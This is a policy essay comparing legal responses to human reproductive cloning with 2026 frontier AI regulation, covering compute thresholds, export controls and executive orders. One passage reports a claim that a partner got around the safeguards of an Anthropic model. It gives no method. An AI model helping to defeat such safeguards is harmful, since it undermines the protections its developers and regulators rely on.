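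The emergency Act lasted less than eight years. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008 repealed it from 1 October 2009 and moved the ban into the 1990 Act. The 1990 Act now allows clinics to place only approved kinds of embryo in a woman, and its definition of an embryo no longer requires that fertilization be complete.

### Naming a technique or naming a result

A drafter can prohibit a method, such as replacing the nucleus of an embryo, or an outcome, such as an embryo that is a genetic copy of somebody. Section 3(3)(d) shows how a method-based ban fails. In 2001 Blears explained that her bill used neither "cloning" nor "cell nuclear replacement" because any list of banned techniques would be out of date within months. The bill instead banned everything except fertilization. That covered unknown techniques but not every clone, because the two halves of a split IVF embryo are clones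 of each other and both come from fertilization. The only barrier to splitting embryos for treatment was the HFEA's refusal to license it.

Canada's Assisted Human Reproduction Act of 2004 defines a "human clone" as an embryo that, through manipulation, has a full double set of chromosomes from a single person, fetus or embryo, living or dead. The definition covers nuclear transfer, embryo splitting and any future method that produces this result. Spain's 1988 law was similarly broad. It prohibited cloning in any variant and any other procedure that could produce identical human beings. Australia's Prohibition of Human Cloning Act 2002 makes it an offence to create a "human embryo clone" and rules out the defence that the clone could not have survived.

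Finland's 1999 act, passed two years after the Dolly announcement, still defined an embryo as a group of cells "resulting from fertilisation". Pattinson and Caulfield conclude that it covers nuclear transfer only through a separate ban on research aimed at cloning human beings, so the act may not cover research cloning.

Broad definitions can ban too much. *Well, Hello Dolly* (Jackson 1999) describes how the drug industry's trade association in the United States protested that many of the cloning bills of 1997 and 1998 were too imprecise. Biologists also speak of cloning genes, cells and tissues, and a loosely worded ban on "human cloning" might have stopped this everyday work in biotechnology. A result-based law avoids this problem if it defines the result exactly, as Canada's does.

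Cell reprogramming poses a problem even for the better definitions. Scientists can return an ordinary skin cell to a state like that of embryonic cells without using an egg or transferring a nucleus. In 2009 Chinese teams produced live mice by injecting such reprogrammed cells into mouse embryos altered to form mainly the placenta. A ban on nuclear transfer would not apply to a similar procedure with human cells.

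Center for Genetics and Society's *Cellular reprogramming and bans on reproductive cloning* reports a proposal by the physician Bernard Lo and colleagues to rewrite the bans. The new wording would prohibit placing in a human or animal uterus any totipotent entity (a cell or group of cells that can grow into a complete organism) that is genetically nearly identical to a person who exists or has existed. The word "nearly" accounts for the DNA that comes from the egg, and the mention of animals closes a gap that British MPs complained about in 2001. Lo's group also wanted the ban to stay until society had debated and accepted cloning, so that it could not lapse as Russia's had.

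The proposal still depends on recognizing a totipotent entity, which is becoming harder. Laboratories now grow embryo models, clusters of stem cells that organize themselves much as an embryo does. If the stem cells came from one adult's skin, the model would share that adult's nuclear genes. Nobody knows whether any such model could develop into a child, and Emily Jackson argues that the experiments needed to find out would be unethical. Those experiments would have been legal in Britain when she wrote in 2024, because the HFEA was working on the assumption that embryo models are not embryos.

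She doubts that judges could extend the law to embryo models as they did to cloned embryos in 2003, when everyone accepted that a cloned embryo was some kind of embryo. Ministers can extend the legal definition by regulation in response to new science, but had never done so. The power is also crude, since using it would subject every embryo model to the full licensing regime for embryos.

### Compute thresholds

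AI legislators face the same choice between regulating a method and regulating its result. Verity Harding, a former policy chief at Google DeepMind, considers the biotechnology debates of the 1970s and 1980s the closest historical match for today's AI debate. Chesterman, reviewing her book, agrees only in part, noting that fertility treatment had an unusually clear purpose, which made red lines easier to draw. AI capability has no such clear line, so legislators have relied on compute thresholds.

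The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California and New York set the threshold for a "frontier model" ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>. This measure is useful because developers can calculate it before training begins, so duties can apply to a model that does not exist yet, and because a number leaves little to argue about in court.

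The computing threshold has the same weakness as the 1990 definition, because it describes how people made the thing when the law was drafted. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier of capability. He attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, though he still considered computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Several of the strongest models in the world in 2026 were therefore not frontier models under the California and New York definitions. The laws may still cover a developer that has trained another model above the threshold. The lower European threshold catches a model trained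 with, say, 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but it will become outdated in the same way if developers keep finding ways to train strong models with less computing power.

The two failures differ in pace. A single nuclear transfer experiment showed that embryos could be made without fertilization, and British lawyers knew within weeks exactly where the problem lay. Algorithms improve a little at a time, so a threshold becomes less effective gradually, and outsiders may not notice. Kaplan added that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models had usually been too high, so anyone who relied on them would have thought that the laws covered more models than they did.

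In 2001 there was already concern about how to enforce a law that depends on how an embryo was made. A constituent of the MP Anne Campbell asked who could tell a cloned embryo from an IVF embryo, and Campbell compared the problem to a stolen watch, which looks like any other watch. Inspecting a finished AI model is similarly difficult because its answers don't show how it was trained, so a regulator has to rely largely on the developer's records.

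Judges are also less able to fix a compute threshold. The law lords could disregard "where fertilisation is complete" because they were sure what Parliament wanted to protect, but a court can hardly read "more than 10<sup>26</sup>" as "very capable", however clear the statute's purpose. The legislature, or someone it has empowered, therefore has to make the change. The European Commission may change the EU threshold, and may also designate a model below it as posing a systemic risk. The designation power resembles British ministers' power to widen the definition of an embryo, except that it can apply to a single model. California's technology department is tasked with recommending new definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

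A result-based rule for AI would name the prohibited capability, as the campaign to prohibit superintelligence does. No change in training methods could make that definition obsolete. But it is much harder to apply than Canada's definition of a clone, because a laboratory can compare an embryo's genes with those of its supposed original, while nobody can test a model for superintelligence before building it. A legislature that bans superintelligence would still need a warning sign, and training computation is one of the few that a regulator can measure in advance.

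## Presidential orders, agency claims and funding bans

The United States had no federal law on embryos like the British or German acts, but ten days after the Dolly announcement President Bill Clinton used his existing control over federal money to respond without a vote in Congress. A year later the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that existing statutes gave it power over cloning. American governments have since used similar measures on frontier AI. In June 2026 two of the most capable AI models went offline within hours because of a single letter.

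### A funding ban in ten days

On 24 February 1997, two days after the announcement of Dolly, Clinton asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a panel that advised him on biotechnology, to review the legal and ethical issues and report within 90 days. On 4 March he sent a memorandum to the heads of all federal departments and agencies, directing that "no Federal funds shall be allocated for cloning of human beings".

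Some limits on funding already existed, and Clinton's *Memorandum on the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings* (1997) explains why he thought them inadequate. In December 1994 he had told the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, not to pay for the creation of embryos for research. Congress then attached a similar condition, called a rider, to the health department's budget. This rider, known as the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, prohibits federal funding for "the creation of a human embryo or embryos for research purposes" and for research that destroys embryos. According to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*, the original text mentioned cloning.

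The rider had two gaps. It bound only the health department, so another agency could in theory have paid for cloning. It also did not explicitly cover embryos created for implantation. A clinic that cloned a child for an infertile couple could have argued that it was treating patients, not doing research. Congress changed the wording in 1997 to describe the Dolly technique more exactly. A rider expires with the spending law that carries it, so Congress has to keep renewing it, much like a time-limited ban.

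Clinton's order closed both gaps, but he told reporters that, as far as he knew, the government was not already funding any work of this kind (*Remarks Announcing the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings*, 1997). The NIH director, Harold Varmus, said the president wanted to reassure the public and give the commission time to think (*Clinton Bans U.S. Funds for Human Cloning Research*, Los Angeles Times).

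Clinton could only ask private funders for a voluntary moratorium. His staff had telephoned people in the biotechnology industry, who seemed glad to be contacted. But the request did not bind privately funded fertility clinics, which were best placed to clone a child.

### The commission's report

The commission reported on 9 June 1997, 105 days after Clinton's request and about two weeks late. It found human cloning "morally unacceptable" and advised Congress to make it illegal to create a child by cloning, whoever paid for the work. The proposed ban would last three to five years, after which Congress would reconsider it (Andrews 1998, *Is There a Right to Clone?*). The commission had thus concluded that a funding ban was not enough. Clinton sent Congress a bill based on this advice, but it never passed.

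The medical profession preferred a moratorium to a statute. Andrews notes that most of the 32 scientific societies in the commission's survey opposed cloning people, but that the infertility societies did not join the call for a ban. Still, the president-elect of one of them, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, told Congress that his society found any attempt to clone an existing person unacceptable.

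### Richard Seed and the FDA's claim

The moratorium depended on everyone's cooperation, and Richard Seed, a Chicago physicist, publicly rejected it. He wanted to raise $2 million for a commercial clinic that would clone children for infertile couples. Andrews dates his first announcement to 5 December 1997, but the uproar followed a radio broadcast on 6 January 1998. Clinton's order could not stop Seed because he did not need federal money.

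In his radio address on 10 January, Clinton again asked Congress for a ban. The next day his health secretary, Donna Shalala, called Seed a "mad scientist" on television. On 13 January the head of the Biotechnology Industry Organization, the industry's main lobby group, told Shalala in a letter that the FDA already had the power to stop Seed. Within days the FDA's acting commissioner agreed, and newspapers reported the agency's claim on 20 January, two weeks after Seed's broadcast.

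Industries rarely volunteer for regulation, but Price's *Does the FDA Have Authority to Regulate Human Cloning?* (1998) suggests that the lobby group did so because it feared a statute more. Republican senators were preparing bills to prohibit any use of nuclear transfer to make a human embryo, which would also have ended research cloning.

In its *Letter about Human Cloning* of 26 October 1998, the FDA told institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects, that cloning a human being fell under its rules for testing unapproved drugs on people. Under those rules, researchers must first file an application with the FDA, which can block a study if it would expose the subjects to unreasonable risk. The FDA said it would not allow any cloning study until researchers had answered major safety questions. According to Price, the penalties under this claim would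 include up to a year in prison for supplying an unlicensed biological product.

The FDA had nominally banned reproductive cloning nationwide under statutes about medicines, but the ban's legal basis was weak. The agency had named the two acts it relied on but had not said how a cloned embryo fitted their definitions. Price considered whether a cloned embryo could be a drug, a medical device or a biological product, and concluded that the agency's claim appeared legally unsupportable. Billy Tauzin, a Republican who chaired the House committee that oversees the FDA, said he did "not find it obvious that a human fetus is a drug", according to BioCentury's *Congress considering cloning legislation*.

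The best argument for the FDA's claim to authority over cloning is a comparison with gene therapy. Zoon (2001), who headed the FDA's center for biological products, told Congress that since 1993 the agency had treated human cells as both drugs and biological products if they were altered outside the body and then given to patients. Gene therapy adds a gene or two to a patient's cells, while nuclear transfer replaces almost all the genes in an egg, so it would be odd to regulate only the smaller change. The comparison is weaker in that gene therapy is given to an existing patient, while cloning produces a new person.

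Even if the courts had accepted the FDA's claim, it would have covered only safety. Zoon said the agency's role was scientific and left the moral questions to others. Tauzin asked whether the agency would have to permit cloning once the safety questions were settled. A ban based on safety would end when cloning became safe, which is when clinics could attract customers most easily. The commission had also relied heavily on safety, but its proposal set a date for Congress to reconsider the moral question.

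### Enforcement in 2001

The FDA did follow up on its 1998 letter, contrary to what The New Atlantis writes, but for more than two years it had little to act against, since Seed never seems to have got far. In March 2001 the agency wrote to Brigitte Boisselier, a chemist who was preparing to clone a dead child for his parents. She was the chief scientist of a cloning project run by the Raelians, a religious movement whose members believe that humans are clones of extraterrestrials. The Washington Post (2001) reported that she wanted to consult her lawyer before deciding whether to accept the FDA's authority, which no court had tested.

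By the end of June, FDA staff had entered Boisselier's secret laboratory and told her to stop. CNN's *FDA Raids Raelian Cloning Lab* (2001) added that a federal grand jury had reportedly subpoenaed her telephone records. Boisselier said she could win in court but would move the cloning work abroad instead. An FDA spokesman called the visit an inspection and said she had agreed not to attempt cloning until its legality was determined, according to Hamilton College's *Doctor Won't Try Human Cloning for Now* (2001). By August her company was working from the Bahamas. Another would-be cloner, Panos Zavos, had already told Congress that he planned to work outside the United States.

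The FDA's claim was enough to make one group leave the country, despite its doubtful legal basis. Boisselier's laboratory was an easy target because her plans were public and she preferred to move rather than go to court. A well-funded clinic with good lawyers might have fought the FDA in court.

The claim also gave opponents of a federal statute an argument, and this effect probably mattered more. The Center for Genetics and Society records that in the Senate's 1998 debate on cloning, some people cited the FDA's claim as a reason to postpone legislation. The Center for Public Integrity reported that the biotechnology lobby argued Congress did not need to act, because Clinton had already banned federal funding and the FDA could enforce existing law. The HFEA's refusal to issue licences had a similar effect in Britain, though it rested on a statute about embryos.

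### Executive action on frontier AI

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023 that imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers. President Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The events that followed show how quickly a government can act, and change course, without a new statute.

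| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs an order on voluntary government access to new models before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a sister model to Mythos 5 with more safeguards, to the public |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls on both models, and Anthropic withdraws them |
| Late June | Commerce allows a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 |
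| 26 June | OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
| Early August | Companies accept the voluntary framework, which the White House does not publish |

The June order took longer than Clinton's, although it required little of companies. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Trump had postponed an earlier version because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. Clinton faced no such pressure because no industry was competing with a foreign rival to clone children.

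The text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models.

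Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains the probable mechanism. Under export control regulations, the department can, by letter, require a company to get a licence to export a particular item. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation a new rule would normally need. The regulations also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The letter barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from the two models. Because the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, it shut the models down for everyone.

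The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the danger justified this. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

The legal doubts resemble those about the FDA in 1998, since both agencies applied an older statute to something its drafters had not considered. Rozenshtein found the export controls at least plausible on their face, but questioned whether using a model over the internet counts as an export when the model never leaves the company's servers. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the existing law might not cover it.

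### Licensing in practice

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these measures add up to a licensing system because the government now decides what standards a new model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. His main evidence is OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-5.6 two weeks after Anthropic had lost its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been planning an open launch and called the change bad news. Conner used the same description in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October article for the legal site Lawfare, and pointed out that the public still did not know which models the framework covered.

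The export controls probably did not contradict the June order in law, although Conner calls them a stark contradiction of it. Under section 3(c), the order itself creates no power to require licences, but Commerce keeps its powers under other statutes. Conner argues more convincingly that a company that has watched a competitor lose its newest products overnight will be reluctant to refuse a voluntary request.

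The system is still much narrower than a licensing statute. It depends on the cooperation of companies that want the government's goodwill, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that it places no restrictions on open models after their release. Chinese developers, who publish many of the strongest open models, have little reason to take part. A statute would also have to state its criteria publicly. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the system's thresholds and list of trusted partners were also secret.

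### Speed against reach and permanence

Executive action took days or weeks in all these cases, while half the countries in the corrected cloning sample took six years or more to pass a statute. But executive action usually has a narrow reach. Clinton's order covered only federal money, and the June 2026 order covers only companies that volunteer. The export controls instead reached too far. Commerce aimed them at foreigners, but they also cut off American users. Even so, they did not cover rival models that, according to Anthropic, could find the same flaws.

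How long such measures last seems to depend on whether anyone with influence opposes them. In 2001 George W. Bush limited federal stem cell funding to research on lines that already existed, and he later vetoed two bills that would have lifted the limit. Barack Obama replaced the policy in 2009, with strong support from scientists and patients. But he agreed with his predecessors on cloning a child, which he called "profoundly wrong", and no comparable group was asking him to fund it. Frontier AI has the backing of wealthy companies, and the United States is competing with China over it, so orders that restrict it are more likely to be reversed, as Bush's stem cell policy was.

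Reversing a policy can also leave the government with weaker legal tools later. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, a Biden-era rule would have put the weights of advanced models, the numbers that make up a trained system, on the export control list. Trump's Commerce Department rescinded the rule in May 2025. When the department wanted to restrict Mythos thirteen months later, it had to rely on a more doubtful reading of the remaining regulations.

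## How parliaments passed new cloning laws

President Clinton could respond to the Dolly announcement in ten days because he acted alone. A parliament has to find time for a bill and a majority for everything in it. Hardly any legislator defended reproductive cloning, but many disagreed about IVF, embryos and research, so a ban passed more easily when the bill left those subjects out. The table covers four countries, from the first official step to the final vote.

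| | Israel | Japan | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First official step | Three bills, March 1997 | Government withholds research funds, March 1997 | Royal commission reports, November 1993 | Health ethics committee reports, December 1998 |
| Policy settled | Scientific committee redrafts the bill, 1998 | Bioethics committee advises a criminal ban, December 1999 | Draft law, May 2001 | Federal and state leaders agree on a ban, April 2002 |
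| Bills that lapsed | None | June 2000 | April 1997, September 2002, November 2003 | None |
| Successful bill | First reading, 2 November 1998 | October 2000 | February 2004, reviving a bill of May 2002 | June 2002 |
| Final vote | 29 December 1998 | 30 November 2000 | March 2004 | December 2002 |
| Years after Dolly | 1.9 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 5.8 |

### Bills about cloning alone

Hagai Merom, who sponsored the successful Israeli bill, told the trade news service BioWorld that reports about Dolly had driven him to propose it. His first draft went well beyond cloning. *The Israeli Approach to Cloning and Embryonic Research* (Ben-Or, 2000) reports that it prohibited any medical experiment related to replicating human genetic traits unless the aim was to heal or prevent disease. The government objected at first, and most of the researchers and doctors who came before the scientific committee of the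 Knesset, Israel's parliament, argued that politicians should not forbid research at all. The committee also met the Chief Rabbis, who accepted genetic medicine but saw cloning as a sign of coming disaster.

The only cloning the committee's new draft banned was the creation of a complete human being genetically identical to another, so research cloning remained legal. The ban was limited to five years. UNESCO had declared in 1997 that reproductive cloning was contrary to human dignity, but the Israeli drafters deliberately avoided saying so and called for a study of its effects on dignity. They added a ban on making a person from eggs or sperm with permanent genetic changes, after a participant pointed out that this technique was closer to use than cloning, but let the health minister permit exceptions.

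The Knesset passed the bill unanimously, 57 days after its first reading. Ben-Or, a lawyer at the justice ministry, says the law's purpose was mainly declaratory, since scientists had told the Knesset that nobody in Israel was trying to clone a person. Few people oppose a ban that doesn't interrupt anyone's work, and by the final vote the scientists had secured what they wanted.

Japan took twice as long, mostly because of its committees. The government withheld money for human cloning research within a month of the Dolly announcement, but its bioethics committee did not recommend a criminal ban until December 1999. The government introduced a bill in April 2000, which lapsed when the prime minister dissolved the lower house. It tried again in October, and parliament passed the law on 30 November. The Center for Public Integrity describes the law as the first comprehensive ban on reproductive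 cloning in Asia.

The Japanese Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place a cloned embryo in a womb. It left research cloning to ministry guidelines and required the government to review the rules within three years, after its advisers had considered how the law should treat human embryos. This let Parliament ban reproductive cloning, which everyone opposed, before it settled the legal status of embryos. The advisers accepted limited research cloning in 2004. The New Atlantis' *Overview of International Human Embryonic Stem Cell Laws* reports that the guidelines later permitted it, although slow approvals held back the work.

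Russia's law of 2002 was also short and temporary, but it came more than five years after Dolly, so such bills do not always pass quickly. The law's preamble justifies the ban by the lack of knowledge about cloning's biological and social consequences, and the law created no criminal offence. Fetyukov (2020), in *Development of Legislation on Human Cloning*, thinks a criminal penalty would be premature, because legislators cannot yet judge how dangerous a breach would be. Other parliaments set prison terms with no better information.

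The four laws mainly about cloning (Israel, Japan, Russia and Australia) passed a median of about four and a half years after Dolly. The median was nearly six years for the eleven broader laws in Pattinson and Caulfield's sample that passed within eight years of Dolly. This is weak evidence that laws mainly about cloning pass sooner, as expected, because there are few cases and the fastest law, Peru's, was a general health statute.

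### Cloning clauses in larger bills

Canada had started long before Dolly. In November 1993 its Royal Commission on New Reproductive Technologies, appointed in 1989, recommended criminal bans on several practices, including embryo cloning. In July 1995 the health minister asked doctors and scientists to observe a voluntary moratorium on nine practices, including cloning. A bill introduced in June 1996 would have made these prohibitions law. It lapsed in April 1997, two months after the Dolly announcement, when the prime minister called an election.

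In October 1997 Pauline Picard, an opposition member of Canada's Parliament, introduced a short bill to add a cloning offence to the Criminal Code. This would have been faster than the comprehensive law the government was working on, but the bill never passed. The government published a draft of its law in May 2001 and introduced a bill a year later. Parliament's session then ended twice before both houses had passed the bill, the second time after the Commons had approved it.

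Canada's Assisted Human Reproduction Act became law on 29 March 2004. It banned cloning, prohibited payment for eggs, sperm and surrogacy, and set up a federal agency to license fertility treatment. The provisions on subjects other than cloning affected existing clinics and patients and involved health powers that the provinces regard as their own. Quebec later challenged much of the Act, though not the cloning ban, and in 2010 the Supreme Court struck down large parts of it. The cloning ban was among the least controversial parts of the law, but Canada did not pass it until seven years after Dolly.

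France took about as long, but for a different reason. Its 1994 bioethics laws already restricted embryo research and required Parliament to re-examine them within five years. The government did not present the revision until June 2001. An election changed the majority in 2002, and Parliament completed the revision only in July 2004. The new law had to settle embryo research, organ donation and genetic testing as well as cloning. The New Atlantis describes the compromise on embryo research as a general ban with exceptions for work likely to allow great therapeutic progress.

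A broad bill can provoke opposition that has little to do with cloning, as happened in Italy. Law 40 of 2004 limited clinics to creating three embryos per treatment cycle and required them to implant every one. Pattinson and Caulfield noted reports that more than a million people had signed a petition for a referendum, twice the number needed to force one. The campaigners mainly targeted the limits on fertility treatment and embryo research.

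A large bill can also be the quickest way to pass a ban if it is already under way, as Switzerland's was in February 1997. In December 2000, less than four years after Dolly, the Australian Parliament inserted a clause against cloning a whole human being into a law on genetically modified organisms. Parliament replaced that clause with the fuller act of 2002. How far along a bill is when the trigger event occurs may therefore matter as much as its breadth.

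### Bans with an expiry date

Ben-Or traces the five-year limit in the Israeli law to the temporary ban that Clinton's bioethics commission had proposed in the United States. The Knesset Research and Information Center's *The Status of Statutory Provisions Prohibiting Cloning* (2009) also names that proposal as the possible origin of temporary cloning laws elsewhere.

A time limit helps a ban win a majority because people can support it for opposite reasons. Pattinson and Caulfield point out that a temporary ban may appeal to people who object to cloning only because it is currently dangerous, and even to people who want cloning eventually and think an initial ban is the best way to get there. People who oppose cloning on principle can also vote for it, since it forbids cloning for now. Ben-Or gives a more practical reason for the time limit, which is that the Knesset did not want to be left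 with an outdated law when the science advanced.

However, there is little evidence that time limits made legislatures act faster. Of the three countries in the survey with temporary bans on reproductive cloning, Israel acted within two years, but Russia and New Zealand took more than five. The effects of the time limits are easier to see when they expired.

| Provision | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
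| Israel's ban on reproductive cloning | 2004, 2009, 2016, 2020 | The Knesset renewed it each time, late on the first two occasions |
| Russia's ban on reproductive cloning | 2007 | It lapsed, and parliament revived it in 2010 |
| Dutch ban on creating embryos for research | 2007 | The cabinet kept it |
| France's review of its 1994 laws | 1999 | Parliament finished in 2004 |
| Australia's review of its 2002 ban | 2005 | Reviewers reported on time, and Parliament allowed research cloning in 2006 |

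If a ban has an expiry date and the legislature does not renew it in time, the banned conduct becomes legal, whereas a ban with only a review clause stays in force. France missed its review deadline by five years, but its rules on embryos continued to apply. Russia's ban on cloning a child expired, and the country had no ban for almost three years. A 2010 amendment removed the expiry date and keeps the ban in force until a new law sets rules for human cloning.

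The Dutch Embryo Act of 2002 permanently banned reproductive cloning, but its ban on making embryos for research, which included research cloning, was open to repeal after a few years. The time limit applied only to the part that legislators disagreed about, which kept the ban on reproductive cloning out of the next debate.

Israel has the longest experience of renewing a temporary cloning ban. In January 2004, as its first five-year ban ended, the Knesset's science committee approved a permanent one. The committee's chair, Mali Polishuk-Bloch, was the only member present for the vote, and two ministers immediately moved to restore the five-year limit. In an interview in Hayadan's *Ban on cloning for five years* (2004), she argued that a permanent ban would not bind later parliaments because any law can be changed. She also noted that the advisory committee, which was supposed to report annually,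 had submitted no reports in the first five years.

The ministers won on the time limit, but the Knesset did not publish the renewal until 31 March, twelve weeks after the old ban had expired. It backdated the ban to 7 January but ruled out prosecuting anyone for what they had done in the gap. The new law raised the maximum prison sentence from two years to four.

The next renewal, due in March 2009, did not pass until October. Meir Sheetrit, who then chaired the committee, accused the government of being "asleep on the job" and said that anyone who had tried to clone a person in the interval would have escaped punishment. The Jerusalem Post's *Anti-cloning law renewed for 7 years* also reports that the committee again rejected a permanent ban because scientists had convinced it that researchers might avoid even non-reproductive work for fear that a later prohibition would stop them from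 finishing it. Sheetrit thought that cloning people would be wrong even if it became safe.

The scientists' argument is not very convincing. The law did not forbid research cloning, and an expiry date leaves researchers less certain about what the next law will contain. Ben-Or had found that some Israeli scientists avoided embryo research because they wrongly believed the law prohibited it completely. Clear rules on research would have corrected that mistake better than a temporary ban on something else.

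Renewal gave the Knesset a regular chance to repair the text. The 1999 law defined a clone as "chromosomally and genetically absolutely identical" to another person, which had the same weakness as the German wording because a clone also carries DNA from the egg. Harkov (2016) reported in *Clone wars* that the 2016 bill aimed to cover every possible method of cloning a person. It passed by 31 votes to 2, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset passes law against human cloning for next 4 years*. The amended *Prohibition of Genetic Intervention* law (1999) defines cloning to include creating a genetically identical embryo. Read literally, that could cover research cloning, though the law's stated purpose is to prevent reproductive cloning.

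In February 2024 the Israeli government proposed extending the ban again, to 31 May 2029. Its *Prohibition of Genetic Intervention Bill* (2024) argues for a short extension because a method suitable for treatment or research might appear within four or five years. It praises the renewal requirement for forcing the Knesset to debate the ban and actively decide to keep it. The bill would also widen the ban on making genetically modified people to cover methods that use cells other than eggs and sperm, which the government called a theoretical possibility.

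The debates have been less regular than that praise suggests. According to the minutes of a July 2024 meeting of the Knesset Science and Technology Committee (*Protocol No. 38*, 2024), the advisory committee had submitted its 2021 report, but the previous Knesset had never set up a science committee to discuss it. By then, no minister had used the power to permit exceptions. The expiry dates at least forced the Knesset to vote, which the annual reports could not do.

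### How Australia opened its ban to research

Australia's 2002 cloning ban began as part of a bill that also regulated research on embryos left over from IVF. Members disagreed strongly about the research, so the House of Representatives split the bill in two. The cloning ban passed the House without opposition, while the research bill passed on a divided vote. The ban also covered research cloning, but both acts required an independent review within three years. The review probably made the total ban easier to accept for legislators who hoped to permit research cloning later.

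A committee chaired by John Lockhart, a retired federal judge, delivered the review on 19 December 2005, exactly three years after the acts became law. It recommended keeping the ban on reproductive cloning and letting scientists create cloned embryos under licence. The cabinet at first declined to change the law. Prime Minister John Howard then allowed his party's members a free vote, and Kay Patterson, who had been health minister when Parliament passed the ban, introduced a private member's bill.

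Australia's Senate approved the bill by 34 votes to 32 in November 2006, and the House followed in December by 82 to 62. The new law allows licensed researchers to create cloned embryos by nuclear transfer but forbids them to let the embryos develop beyond fourteen days. In 2002, Parliament had banned cloning for both reproduction and research. The 2006 law allowed only research cloning, which scientists wanted. The close Senate vote suggests that a permissive law would have been hard to pass in 2002.

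The review clause gave supporters of research cloning an official report and a fixed occasion to raise the subject, but they still had to overcome the cabinet's refusal and win two close votes. In the Netherlands, no such majority formed, so the 2007 reconsideration left the ban on creating research embryos in place.

### What the statistical studies explain

Stabile (2006), in *National Determinants of Cloning Policy*, used multiple logistic regression to test which national characteristics predicted support for research cloning. She classed countries that had expressed support as permissive and those that had not as restrictive. With other factors held constant, countries with higher incomes per person and permissive abortion laws were more likely to support research cloning. The Catholic share of the population had no significant effect.

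The result for abortion makes sense, because a country that gives a fetus limited legal protection has less reason to protect an embryo a few days old. The result for Catholics is more surprising. Catholic influence may work partly through abortion law, in which case the Catholic share of the population would add little once the model includes that law. Canada is one clear exception to the pattern. It is rich and has had no criminal law on abortion since 1988, yet it prohibits research cloning.

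Stabile's model could not explain why countries banned reproductive cloning, because every country opposed it and a regression needs some variation in the outcome. It also did not measure time, so a country that announced its position in 1998 counted the same as one that announced the same position in 2005, and announcing a position did not mean that a country had passed a law. In *Politics as Usual or Bringing Religion Back In?* (2008), the political scientist Simon Fink examines how parties, institutions, economic interests and religion influence embryo research laws. His study also helps explain how strict a law is, but it explains much less about how soon the law passed.

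To study timing, a researcher would need a different method, such as event-history analysis, which estimates the chance that a country legislates in a given year if it has not yet done so. This method also keeps countries without a law in the data. The model could include events that mattered in Canada and Switzerland, such as an election or a bill already under way. Income alone would be a poor predictor of the order in which countries legislated. Peru, one of the poorer countries in Pattinson and Caulfield's survey, was among the first to legislate after Dolly, and Luxembourg, one of the richest, still had no statute in 2004.

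## Why the US Congress never passed a ban while the states legislated

Israel and Japan passed their bans by leaving research cloning out. The US Congress could have done the same at any time after 1997 but never did. Members of both parties said that nobody should clone a child, and the House of Representatives twice passed a ban by a wide margin, but no bill got through both chambers. Meanwhile, seventeen states banned reproductive cloning. Frontier AI has produced a similar division, with several states passing laws while Congress has spent much of its time on the subject arguing over whether to override them.

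### The Senate's failed attempt of February 1998

Vernon Ehlers, a House Republican, introduced the first bill in early March 1997, days after the Dolly announcement, proposing a fine of up to $5,000 for anyone who used a human body cell to produce a clone. According to The New Atlantis, it never came to a vote, and neither did two Senate bills from early 1998. The bill from Ben Nighthorse Campbell, a Republican, would have banned cloning for any purpose, along with any research meant to create a human embryo, which would also have restricted work on IVF. The bill from Dianne Feinstein, a Democrat, would have banned only placing a cloned embryo in a womb, for ten years, with a fine of $1 million, and it expressly protected research cloning.

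Republican leaders backed another bill, by Christopher Bond and Bill Frist, which would have made it a federal crime to use nuclear transfer for human cloning. They introduced it on 3 February 1998, four weeks after Richard Seed's broadcast, and the majority leader, Trent Lott, brought it to the floor eight days later. Feinstein responded with a filibuster, prolonging debate to prevent a vote. Ending a filibuster takes the votes of 60 of the 100 senators, and Lott got 42. Twelve Republicans voted against him, including Strom Thurmond, one of the most conservative members of the Senate. Feinstein's own bill never left committee.

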